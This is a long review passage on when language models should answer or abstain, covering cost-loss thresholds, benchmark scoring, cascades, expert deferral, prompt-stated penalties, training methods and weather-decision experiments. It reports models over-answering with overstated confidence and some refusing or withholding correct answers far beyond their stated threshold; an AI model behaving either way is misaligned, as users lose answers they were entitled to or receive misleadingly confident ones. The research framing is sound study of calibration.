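This is the cost-loss rule again, with C = 1 + C_R and L = 1 + L_i. For example, the question "When is a piece of evidence hearsay?" has an L_i of 4.77. In the main setting, C_R is 2, so a model should answer if it is at least 2.77/5.77, or 48%, sure. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct definition and earned 1 point. Gemini 3.6 Flash replied that it couldn't answer and lost 2 points.

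The rule assumes that the question is known to have an answer. If there is a probability *u* that it has none, the threshold for answering rises to [L_i − C_R + *u*(1 + C_R)]/(1 + L_i). With a 20% chance that the hearsay question had no proper answer, the threshold would be 58%.

The rule also calls for a lot of guessing at the main setting. Half of the questions have an L_i of 2 or less. When one of these questions has an answer, its threshold is zero or lower, so a model given this information should guess however unsure it is.

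### Results for 20 models

Lei and colleagues summarize each model's results in a score called UtilityAUC. They rank a model's replies by a confidence score, keep the top *k*, replace the rest with refusals and average the points. They repeat this for every *k*, average the results and rescale them so that 0 is the worst possible result and 1 the best. In the main comparison, the confidence score was 1 for an answer and 0 for a refusal. The models worked without extended reasoning and were instructed to answer only if they had enough information and were confident. The instructions did not include L_i or C_R.

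| Model | Correct, when an answer exists | Refused, when none exists | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 0.779 |
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 59.8% | 59.5% | 0.635 |

GPT-5.6 Sol answered the most questions correctly of all 20 models, but Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest UtilityAUC. The published rates imply that for every 100 questions in the whole benchmark, Sol gave about 37 right answers and 30 wrong ones, while Gemini gave 31 right and 12 wrong. Of Sol's 18 extra wrong answers, about 15 were to questions that had no answer.

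Sol may therefore be the better model for someone who asks only answerable questions. On the answerable half of the benchmark, Sol was wrong 22% of the time and refused 3%, while Gemini was wrong 16% of the time and refused 23%. If both models' mistakes carried the same average penalty, Sol would score higher on this half unless that penalty was above 7.9, and the mean penalty across the whole benchmark is 5.1. The ranking depends heavily on the decision to make half of the questions unanswerable, and nobody has shown that real users ask unanswerable questions that often.

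UtilityAUC also makes mediocre results look good. The published mean and median costs imply that a model that refused all 15,000 questions would score at least 0.68, which is more than GPT-5.4 Mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 scored, and possibly more than several others. A reader who sees 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1 could easily miss that the model may have done no better than if it had refused every question.

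All four models tested with extended reasoning got more answerable questions right but refused fewer unanswerable ones. UtilityAUC rose from 0.70 to 0.73 for GPT-5.6 Luna and hardly changed for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.7 Plus. It fell from 0.75 to 0.69 for MiMo V2.5 because the model refused only 58% of unanswerable questions, down from 82%.

Changing C_R between 0.5 and 4 had little effect on the ranking of the 20 models. The ranking began to shift noticeably at 8 and changed substantially from 16 upward, as models that answer more readily, such as Sol, overtook cautious ones.

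The researchers derive C_R from a limited budget for handling refused questions. If a help desk can take only a limited number of these questions, the best policy is the same as if every needless refusal carried a fixed penalty equal to the value of one more place in the queue. When the desk has spare capacity, the penalty is zero.

Even a C_R of zero is too high for many users, because it assumes that someone who gets no answer loses the whole benefit of a correct one. A law student with a textbook on her desk loses only the minute it takes to look up hearsay. If she still gets nine tenths of the benefit, C_R is −0.9 and her threshold rises from 48% to 98%. UtilityBench doesn't allow negative values of C_R, so it can't represent people with a quick and reliable fallback.

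### How good are the costs?

To check the models' judgments of harm, 25 master's and doctoral students made the same kind of comparisons for 1,500 questions. Their ranking correlated with the models' at 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. The agreement also held within individual test sets, so it doesn't come only from obvious differences, such as those between medicine and trivia.

This is fairly good evidence about the order of the costs, but not about their size. If every L_i were ten times as large, the correlation would still be 0.71, but the threshold for the hearsay question would rise from 48% to 94%. The ratios between costs are also doubtful, because the method infers them from how consistently judges rate one mistake as worse than another. Judges would always agree that losing $101 is worse than losing $100, and with enough such comparisons the method would estimate the first loss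 to be many times larger.

*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* derives costs from signals such as the margin of the annotators' vote, which avoids judgments of harm. A mistake then costs more when the right answer was obvious. This can work for content moderation, where an error on a borderline post may matter little. It would work poorly for drug doses, where a case that divides experts can be as dangerous as a clear one.

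Even with perfect judging, one cost per question couldn't suit both the novelist and the clinician in the dose example. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence of how much the user matters. It collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A language model then rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, first without a profile of the user and then with one. For users with several serious vulnerabilities, such as debt combined with chronic illness, the typical rating of the same advice fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For the least vulnerable users, it stayed the same or rose.

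The researchers did not validate these ratings against human experts, and a model may lower its rating simply because the profile draws attention to danger. Still, the result suggests that a question's average cost can badly understate the risk to some of the people who ask it. The researchers also tried adding up to five personal details to the questions, choosing either those that users said they would probably mention or those that professionals considered most relevant, but neither set fully closed the gap between the two kinds of rating.

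### Fallbacks with a known price

The cost of an abstention is easier to measure when an organization controls what happens next. In a *cascade*, a cheap model tries each question first and passes the difficult ones to a more expensive model. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) lets the models abstain as well. Its loss function counts each error as 1 and each abstention as a chosen fraction λₐ, then adds the cost of running the models. λₐ is the cost-loss ratio, because it is the penalty for an abstention divided by the penalty for an error.

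One study found that letting the cheap model abstain without consulting the expensive one helps. Questions that are too hard for a small model are often too hard for a large one, so the organization can avoid paying for a second attempt. Across six sets of questions, this reduced running costs by 13.0% and errors by 5.0% on average, while abstentions rose by 4.1%. The overall loss, averaged over many possible prices, fell by only 2.2%.

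Zellinger and Thomson found that on hard mathematics problems, sending everything straight to the large model was generally better than using a cascade once an error cost more than $0.10, if waiting cost nothing. The exception was a cascade whose first model was unusually good at judging its own answers, which remained better in most scenarios even with errors priced as high as $10,000. These experiments did not use the framework's price of abstention.

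Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, add a human expert as the last step after two language models. They set the loss from a referral at a tenth of the loss from an error, which implies that a model should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. They also assume that the expert is always right. The full cascade had a lower total loss than either model alone on three of four question sets, but showed no clear gain on the fourth, the MedQA medical exam questions.

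However, their system doesn't apply the 90% threshold directly. The large model refers a question when its estimate of *p* is unstable and answers when the estimate is stable, regardless of how high or low the estimate is. It would therefore give the user an answer that reliably has a 50% chance of being right, at an expected loss of 0.5, even though a referral costs 0.1.

The cost of referring a case to an expert can also change by the hour. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study experts with a queue of cases and prove that the best threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the marginal cost of a referral to the cost of an error. The marginal cost includes the expert's fee and all the extra waiting that the referral causes.

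Suppose an error costs $100, an expert charges $10 and each minute of waiting costs $1. The expert has a 50% chance of finishing a case each minute. If no more cases will arrive, the formula gives a threshold of 89% when the queue is empty and 49% when 20 cases are already waiting, which raises the cost of a referral to $51. If more cases are on their way, the threshold should be lower still, because each referral also delays the people behind it.

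This calculation leaves out one benefit of referrals, which is that they show how accurate the model is. In this study, the system gets feedback on an answer only when an expert reviews the case. If it stops referring answers at some confidence level too early, it may never get the feedback showing that they are often wrong. The algorithm therefore assumes the worst plausible accuracy at each level until experts have reviewed enough cases.

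Sometimes the expert has to read the system's answer before she can decide whether to use it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on professional tasks from 44 occupations. According to *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reanalysis of the results, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do one of these tasks and 109 minutes to review a draft. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred it to the expert's own work 39% of the time. If the expert reviews one draft and does the task herself when the draft is unsatisfactory, she works only 1.12 times as fast as she would alone.

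In this situation, the expert spends 109 minutes more after a bad draft than after an abstention. She should want a draft only if its chance of being usable is above 109/404, or 27%. If GPT-5 had abstained on exactly the tasks where its draft would fail, the same figures imply a speedup of 1.38 instead of 1.12. Abstaining would help less if experts could repair bad drafts. *Counting the Bandages* gives a range of 1.12 to 3.56 for the speedup, depending on how long repairs take.

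### Losses that fall on other people

So far, the person who chooses whether to rely on an answer has also borne the loss. Suppose instead that a garage owner asks a chatbot whether he can pour leftover solvent down the drain. Calling the local waste office would cost him $20 worth of time. If he relies on a wrong answer, he loses $50 and people downstream lose $1,950. His own threshold is 1 − 20/50, or 60%, but if everyone's losses are counted, the threshold is 1 − 20/2,000, or 99%.

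A calibrated hedge is never worse than an abstention for an ideal user who bears the whole loss, but it can be worse overall when other people bear some of it. If the chatbot answers with 80% confidence, the garage owner will rationally pour the solvent away. This is better for him than an abstention but much worse for the people downstream. The expected loss to everyone together is $400, compared with $20 if the chatbot had abstained and he had called the office.

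There is a good case for letting users set the ratio when they bear the loss. Unlike a developer or regulator, the freelancer knows whether she has an accountant. When the loss falls on others, she may still know the most about the cost, C, but she has less reason to report the loss, L, honestly.

The organization that deploys the system has better information about typical cases. A hospital knows how long a pharmacist takes to check a dose and can record what happens after errors. Zellinger and Thomson define the "user" whose prices matter as the organization that deploys the model. But its costs can differ from everyone else's, which can push the threshold either way. A chatbot company may lose customers when its system abstains and lose nothing from errors that nobody traces back to it, so it will favor a low threshold. An organization that fears lawsuits may prefer a high one, since it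 doesn't pay for the time its users spend looking things up.

A regulator can account for losses that users and deployers ignore, for example by making them pay for the harm, which would bring their own L closer to the total. Zellinger and Thomson note that new laws on malpractice payouts could raise the price of a medical error in this way. But the incentive can be weak. Their malpractice estimate implies that only about one error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, so doctors and hospitals will bear only a small part of the average loss unless payouts are far larger than the harm in each case.

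A regulator could instead require systems to abstain below a fixed confidence on certain subjects. This protects third parties even when nobody can trace the harm, but it doesn't account for differences in fallbacks. It can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. A wrong dose can harm a patient in an ambulance, but so can the delay while a paramedic looks up the right one.

A minimum loss would avoid some of this rigidity. If the rule for solvent questions required counting at least $1,950 of harm to others, the garage owner's threshold would be 99%. A farmer who also had $50 at stake, but would have to spend $200 on a trip to the waste office, would have a threshold of 90%. Deployers could then choose the cheapest system that meets the rule. *ML Compass* (Digalakis, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats compliance as one of the requirements that an organization weighs when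 it selects a model.

A single cost per question is a weakness when users bear the loss, but it is more reasonable when others do, because the solvent does the same damage to the river whoever asked about it. A benchmark could combine a shared estimate of the harm to others with each user's own loss and fallback, though no published benchmark appears to do this yet.

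## Whether models adjust to stated stakes

Suppose a regulator has set the garage owner's threshold at 99%. The chatbot's developer could put the threshold in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. Or the model could report its confidence, and the garage owner or a simple program could compare it with 99%. The first arrangement spares the user from dealing with probabilities, but it works only if the model's decisions follow the threshold.

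### Announced penalties

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on four-option multiple-choice questions. The prompt stated the points for a right answer and a wrong one, and a refusal earned zero. With 1 point for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one, a model should answer only if it is at least 89% sure. With 8 points and −1, the threshold is 11%, so even a blind guess, which has a 25% chance of being right, is better than refusing.

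The models answered too often when the penalty for errors was high and refused too often when it was low. In the most extreme case, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best, but the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time on graduate-level science questions. When wrong answers carried no penalty, the models still refused some questions.

The models did much better when the researchers replaced the science questions with a pure gamble that had the same payoffs. Where refusing was always best, they now refused 93% to 99% of the time. So they could weigh the payoffs, but not while also answering a question and judging their own chance of being right.

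Wu and colleagues therefore split the task into three prompts, for the answer, the confidence and the decision. On the science questions with an 8-point penalty, this raised the average score from −3.47 to −1.31, still far below the zero a model would get by refusing every question. When the penalty for errors was small, splitting the task lowered the average score slightly. Listing the same three steps in a single prompt helped little or not at all.

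Newer models have shown the same over-answering. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, with penalties from 0.1 to 100. The models abstained about equally often at every penalty, although the implied confidence thresholds for answering ranged from 9% to 99%. Most of their answers to the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam were wrong, so they should have abstained on most questions at high penalties, but they still answered almost all of them. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

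The models' stated confidence also hardly changed with the penalty. The penalty for a mistake doesn't affect the chance that an answer is right, and a user needs stable confidence to apply her own threshold, but the paper's abstract treats the lack of change as a further failure.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, got similar results from 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, at penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. A model that gets 10% wrong at a penalty of 100 averages about −9 per question.

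Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, found one payoff that does change a model's behavior. They told GPT-5 mini three payoffs and multiplied them by 100, one at a time. Whenever the model abstained, they asked for its best guess to see whether it had withheld a right or wrong answer. The thresholds in the table follow from the payoffs.

| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Implied threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
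|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 70% | 48% | 10% |
| 100 | −1 | 0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 6% |
| 1 | −100 | 0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 9% |
| 1 | −1 | 40 | never answer | 78% | 32% |

The larger penalty should have made the model withhold nearly everything, but it had no visible effect. The larger reward for abstaining had a big effect, though the model still gave many answers when an answer could earn at most 1 point and an abstention earned 40. The model apparently reacted to the offer of a reward without comparing answering with abstaining.

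Wording that said nothing about stakes also affected coverage more than the penalty did. The full *I-CALM* prompt includes five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. Removing these principles raised GPT-5 mini's coverage from 56% to 68%. A plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain cut the coverage of Llama 3 8B, a small model, to 0.2%.

### Permission to abstain

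If wording can have such large effects, a model that abstains often under a stated threshold may be responding only to the word "abstain", not to the threshold. Moon (2026) tried to separate these two effects in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. The main tests used 12 versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three stages of training. They answered 500 short factual questions under Kalai and colleagues' open rubric, with and without the extra line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often they abstained, with two larger models for comparison.

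| | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12, without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Average of 12, with the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B, without the line | 7% | 19% | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B, with the line | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, without the line | 9% | 66% | 67% | 66% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, with the line | 57% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

At a threshold of 75%, adding the line raised the average from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased the average, but lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. A tester who ran only the 75% prompt with the line would have thought these models very cautious.

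Abstention with the line already averaged 93%, which left little room for it to rise and may explain the flat result. Four other models had more room, abstaining on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, but a higher threshold still raised their rates by at most 3.4 points.

Moon also checked each question separately. A model following the rule declines a question at a threshold of 50% only if it thinks its answer has at most a 50% chance of being right, so it should also decline that question at a threshold of 90%. A model that declines at 50% and answers at 90% can't be comparing one fixed estimate with the stated threshold. This test doesn't require knowing the model's estimate.

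Without the extra line, the 12 versions broke this rule on 1.4% to 40.1% of questions across five thresholds from 50% to 99%, averaging 13.5%. The figures depend on what counts as an abstention, since these models often declined indirectly. When Moon counted only replies that declined in their first sentence, the three OLMo 3 versions broke the rule on 32% to 54% of questions and the other nine on at most 2.3%. A stated threshold might also change a model's estimate of its own chances, which would justify some of the reversals.

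Passing the test doesn't prove that a model follows the rule, because a model that always abstains gets a perfect score. With the extra line, the 12 versions broke the rule on no more than 7.6% of questions. We'd expect that result from models that rated nearly all their answers as more likely wrong than right, but such ratings would have been far too pessimistic. With calibrated estimates of their chances of being right, the same models could have answered 46% of the questions at the 50% threshold, and 71% of those answers would have been right.

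Another experiment removed the need for models to judge their own accuracy. Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. They averaged 0.18 when the question and answer were removed and only the numbers remained. This agrees with the gambling result, though the effect is much weaker. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 with its answer in view, so it could partly apply a threshold to a probability it was given. It still abstained only 3 percentage points more often when the threshold for its own answers rose from 50% to 90%.

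### Confidence without the user's threshold

Some models abstain more often when they are less confident. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four options each and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the options. They then asked the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. When GPT-4o's confidence in the first round was ten points higher, it was about 12 points less likely to abstain. Confidence predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did. Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek and Qwen 80B behaved similarly.

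The researchers also tried to change Gemma's confidence directly. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that separated confident answers from doubtful ones, and pushed the activity along it while the model answered. Gemma's abstention rate fell from 66.5% with the strongest push toward doubt to 7.0% with the strongest push toward confidence. This is good evidence that activity along the direction controls abstention, but it is less clear that the direction represents confidence in the answer. The researchers chose their examples of confident and doubtful answers by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the abstention option, so the direction may partly represent a willingness to abstain.

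GPT-4o's abstentions weren't very useful. When it had to answer every question, it got 63.7% right. When it could abstain, it withheld 56.6% of its answers, and only 69.1% of the rest were right. Assuming its underlying answers didn't change, about 60% of those it withheld were correct. The prompt included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option, which probably made the model too cautious.

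In a final experiment, the prompt gave a threshold from 0 to 100% and told the model to silently compare its confidence with that threshold. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o was much stricter than its instructions. At a stated threshold of only 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when it was 80% confident. According to the same fitted formula, at a threshold of zero it would still abstain half the time when it was 54% confident.

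The prompt's wording mattered here too. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. Gemma can respond to a threshold, but a user who types one into an ordinary prompt can't assume it will.

These findings are compatible with the flat results, because a model can use its confidence to decide when to abstain but apply a cutoff that barely changes with the user's instructions. The form of the instruction may also matter. A model told to answer only when it is more than 90% confident doesn't have to work out that threshold from a penalty of 9. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested with stated thresholds abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

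### Which models these tests cover

Much of this evidence comes from old or small models. The gambling and steering studies used models that are now well out of date, and Moon tested no model above 32 billion parameters. The most recent commercial models in the penalty studies (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) are small versions built for speed. The strongest models in any of these tests are the four frontier models, which date from late 2025 or earlier. No published test of this kind appears to cover Claude Fable 5.2 or other models of its generation.

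Some evidence suggests that larger models do better. In three of the model families Moon tested, the larger model responded more to the threshold when told the probability. OLMo 2 32B was also one of the few models to beat constant abstention at 75%, saving its users 33% of what they would have spent looking everything up. So it would be rash to assume that the newest models ignore thresholds. Anyone can check by asking a model a few hundred questions at 50% and again at 90%, with the rest of the prompt unchanged, and counting how many it declines at 50% but answers at 90%.

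### Training models to follow a threshold

Most models have never been trained to follow a threshold, so developers might simply train them to do it. The easiest method is to train a separate model for each error penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics. The model trained with no penalty got 11.4% of problems wrong and almost never abstained, while the one trained with a penalty of 10 got 2.75% wrong and abstained on 34%. For a user with a penalty of 10, whose threshold is 91%, relying on the first model costs about 25% more than looking everything up, and relying on the second costs 35% less.

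But a general chatbot can't use a separate model for every user. When the researchers trained one model with penalties that varied from prompt to prompt, its abstention rate rose by only 8 points between the lowest and highest penalty, compared with 34 points across the separate models. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* had also tested a varying threshold in the prompt, but the threshold had no effect on its model's behavior.

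He and colleagues traced that failure to a step in GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO samples a group of replies to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes the model more likely to give replies that scored above the average and less likely to give those that scored below it.

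Suppose a group has seven abstentions and one wrong answer. The wrong answer's reward is −1 at a threshold of 50% and −9 at 90%. GRPO's division turns both into −2.65, so the model gets no indication that the second mistake was worse. A right answer in its place would get +2.65, exactly as much as the wrong one loses, as if the penalty were always 1. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, likewise conclude that models that rarely answer learn a threshold of 50%, whatever threshold the developer intended. They also found that within ten training steps a model could stop answering questions it could still solve.

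Leaving out the division restores the difference between thresholds, but a wrong answer at 90% then counts nine times as much as one at 50%, so strict thresholds dominate training and make it unstable. He and colleagues therefore multiply all rewards at threshold *t* by (1 − *t*)ᵇ and raise *b* steadily from 0 to 1 during training. This doesn't change which questions a model should answer. In cost-loss terms, the rewards start as savings in units of C, as in BAS, and end as savings in units of L.

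The method, called RLEC, made the 4-billion-parameter model abstain more often as the threshold rose. On average over eight sets of questions, it abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 10% and about 49% at a threshold of 90%, and the share of its answers that were correct rose from about 68% to 81%. On competition mathematics, it responded to threshold changes of a few percentage points and kept becoming more cautious up to 95%, although it had seen no threshold above 90% in training. When the researchers put the division back, the model abstained equally often at every threshold.

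However, 81% accuracy is not good enough for a user who asked for 90%. The shortfall was worst on factual recall. On SimpleQA Verified, the answers' accuracy averaged 38 points below the threshold for the smaller model and 37 for the larger, so users would have done better to look everything up. He and colleagues also didn't test the method at a threshold as high as the clinician's 98%.

Terven and colleagues found a much smaller effect from putting thresholds in the prompt. Training cut Qwen3-14B's coverage on TriviaQA from 79% to 28%, and the share of its answers that were wrong from 43% to 22%. But the model hardly learned to distinguish between thresholds. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced its coverage by 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points for a model whose training reward ignored the stated threshold.

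The ablations by He and colleagues suggest a reason. Terven and colleagues did not divide by the standard deviation, but they used the rewards with *b* = 1 throughout. When He and colleagues tried that, their model also failed to tell thresholds apart. With these rewards, a right answer always earns 1 more than a wrong one, so a group of replies without any abstentions contains no information about the threshold. The two studies differ in other ways, though. Terven and colleagues trained on only 504 questions, compared with 30,000 for RLEC, and their three runs gave different results.

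A model may also learn to abstain only in response to a particular prompt. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 50% and 90%. At the untrained threshold of 30%, it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at 50%, when it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds did better, answering 64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt made both versions answer about 93% of questions at the 75% threshold, so a user could disable abstention by asking for a short answer.

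### Applying the threshold outside the model

The alternative is to ask the model for its confidence and let a program decide whether to answer. The program applies the threshold consistently, so it can't answer a question at a 90% threshold that it declined at 50%. Whether the user benefits depends on how accurate the model's confidence is.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* compares models' own decisions with those of a program that applies the correct threshold to their stated confidence. These results are for Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above, on a scale where abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores about −1.

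| Model | Model decides | Program decides |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.69 | −0.004 |

The program improved the results of all ten models, but none reached zero. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89% on questions it mostly got wrong, and many of its wrong answers therefore passed even a strict threshold. GPT-5 nano came closest to zero, probably because its lower confidence made the program withhold nearly all of its answers.

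Zong and colleagues report that their prompt identifies wrong answers 28.7% better than a cutoff on stated confidence when both withhold the same number of answers. That figure averages a 78% improvement for Llama 3 8B, a 16% improvement for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and an 8% decline for GPT-5 mini. A cutoff applied outside the model may therefore work better for models whose stated confidence is already informative.

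Recalibrating the confidence first should help with the overconfidence. Moon asked the small models whether their own answers were true, used the probability of "true" as the confidence, and adjusted it with labeled answers from the same sets of questions. The next table compares the share of lookup expense this saved with the share saved when the models decided for themselves after seeing the "I abstain" line.

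| Threshold | Model decides | Program decides |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 18% |
| 75% | 3% | 5% |
| 90% | −5% | 1% |

Perfect selection would have saved about 47% at every threshold, because the models could answer about 47% of the questions correctly. The program did clearly better than the models at the 50% threshold. At the stricter thresholds it could safely release very few answers, and the difference at 75% could easily be due to chance.

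The advantage can disappear on new questions. When Moon adjusted the confidences on TriviaQA and applied them to PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, the program released 29% of answers at the 75% threshold. So many were wrong that users would have done better to look everything up, and better still to rely on the "I abstain" line. In the reverse direction, the program withheld too many answers but still did better than the line at the 50% threshold. Terven and colleagues saw a similar loss with their trained selector. On TriviaQA, it released 31% of answers, 14.5% of them wrong, while the model's calibrated confidence released 20%, with 23% wrong. On NQ-Open, the selector was still better on average than the calibrated confidence, but no better than looking everything up.

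A developer can avoid this by recalibrating on checked answers to questions that users actually ask. For OLMo 3 7B at a threshold of 75%, the program scored lower than always abstaining when recalibrated on 100 labeled questions, and higher when recalibrated on 200. But users' questions may change, and the recalibration may stop working without anyone noticing.

He and colleagues compared the two arrangements by training the same base model both ways. The RLCR-trained version reported a confidence and a program applied the threshold, while the RLEC-trained version was trained to apply the threshold itself. The table shows the average saving, in units of L, for the 30-billion-parameter model at thresholds from 0 to 90%.

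| Questions | Program decides (RLCR) | Model decides (RLEC) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.360 | 0.353 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.355 | 0.336 |
| GPQA | 0.123 | 0.112 |
| HotpotQA | 0.218 | 0.258 |
| AA-Omniscience | −0.173 | −0.015 |
| SimpleQA Verified | −0.311 | −0.132 |
| All eight sets, pooled | 0.236 | 0.261 |

The program was slightly better on mathematics and science, and the model did better on factual questions. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the program was ahead overall, 0.235 to 0.214. These differences are too small and inconsistent to show that either arrangement is generally better at choosing which answers to give.

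The two approaches differ more in what they show the user. With RLEC, someone who gets an answer at a threshold of 75% learns only that the answer passed. If she then realizes that a mistake would be more serious than she thought, she has to ask again at a higher threshold. With a reported confidence, she could already see whether the answer is still good enough, and a developer can check and recalibrate the confidence without retraining the model. Che and colleagues also recommend training models to report confidence, by rewarding correct answers and honest confidence and applying the threshold only when people use the model.

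## Whether people can use a hedge

A reported confidence helps a user who compares it with her own threshold and acts on the result. For such a user, a calibrated hedge is never worse than an abstention. But real readers may misunderstand the number, apply the wrong threshold or ignore the uncertainty. Some of the most direct evidence comes from weather research, in which psychologists have paid students to play the role of the council dealing with icy roads.

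### Salting roads with probabilities

Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) put a hopeful result in the title of their paper, *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*. LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), which Joslyn supervised, describes experiments of this kind in detail.

In the first, 304 students managed a town's roads for 120 imaginary winter nights. Each night they could pay $1,000 for salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Their cost-loss ratio was 1/6, so they should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%. Everyone saw a temperature forecast. One group also saw the probability of freezing, and another saw it as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"). A third group got advice from a computer that followed the 17% rule.

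LeClerc doubled the typical forecast error for half of the nights. The table gives the average expected expense per night for students who saw the more accurate forecasts first. Expected expense does not depend on how the weather happened to turn out.

| What the students saw | Accurate forecasts | Less accurate forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $1,064 | $1,521 |
| Temperature and advice | $1,051 | $1,459 |
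| Temperature and probability | $1,015 | $1,355 |
| Temperature and frequency | $1,013 | $1,320 |
| Best possible decisions | $924 | $1,000 |

Students who saw probabilities or frequencies decided better than the other students. They salted on 77% of the nights when they should have, compared with 70%, and on 16% of the nights when they shouldn't have, compared with 26%. Percentages and frequencies worked about equally well. But the advantage disappeared among students who saw the less accurate forecasts first, and these students also trusted the later, more accurate forecasts less.

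LeClerc compares the groups with each other and with perfect decisions. Under the cost-loss model, they can also be compared with a manager who ignores the forecasts and salts every night for $1,000. Every group in the table did worse than this manager, although the students who were given probabilities fell short by less.

The students' mistakes explain why. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students who were given probabilities salted less often than students who weren't. Some students reported the probability at which they started salting, which averaged about 30%, nearly twice the right threshold. Of the 155 students who saw a probability or frequency, only two described anything like dividing the cost by the penalty.

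The payment scheme may have made the students more reckless than a real road manager. They earned $1 for every $1,000 by which their final balance exceeded $24,000, the amount left after salting every night. A student who always salted earned nothing, the same as one who gambled and lost, so gambling was the only way to make money.

### Probabilities or advice

A system that knows a user's threshold could tell her whether to rely on an answer. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, compared this kind of advice with probabilities. In each of 100 rounds, students could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. Protection cost some of them 25 tokens and others 75. The chance of a loss changed from round to round and averaged 50%, so without a forecast the first group should always have paid and the second never.

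The next table shows how often students chose correctly when the right choice was their usual best action and when it was an exception.

| Cost-loss ratio and right choice | Probability | Advice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, pay as usual | 78% | 87% | 83% |
| 0.25, take the risk this time | 94% | 68% | 91% |
| 0.75, take the risk as usual | 81% | 86% | 83% |
| 0.75, pay this time | 88% | 62% | 82% |

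Advice was better at keeping people to their usual action and probabilities were better at moving them away from it, but neither had a clear advantage overall. If the chances of a loss were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, as the paper's benchmark suggests, students would have made the right choice in 82% or 83% of rounds with probabilities, 80% or 83% with advice, and 83% or 85% with both.

This matters for AI because users differ in what they usually do. A clinician who normally looks everything up may need to see a number before she believes a particular answer is safe to use. But a plain warning may work better than a number at keeping her cautious about the other answers.

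### The boy who cried wolf

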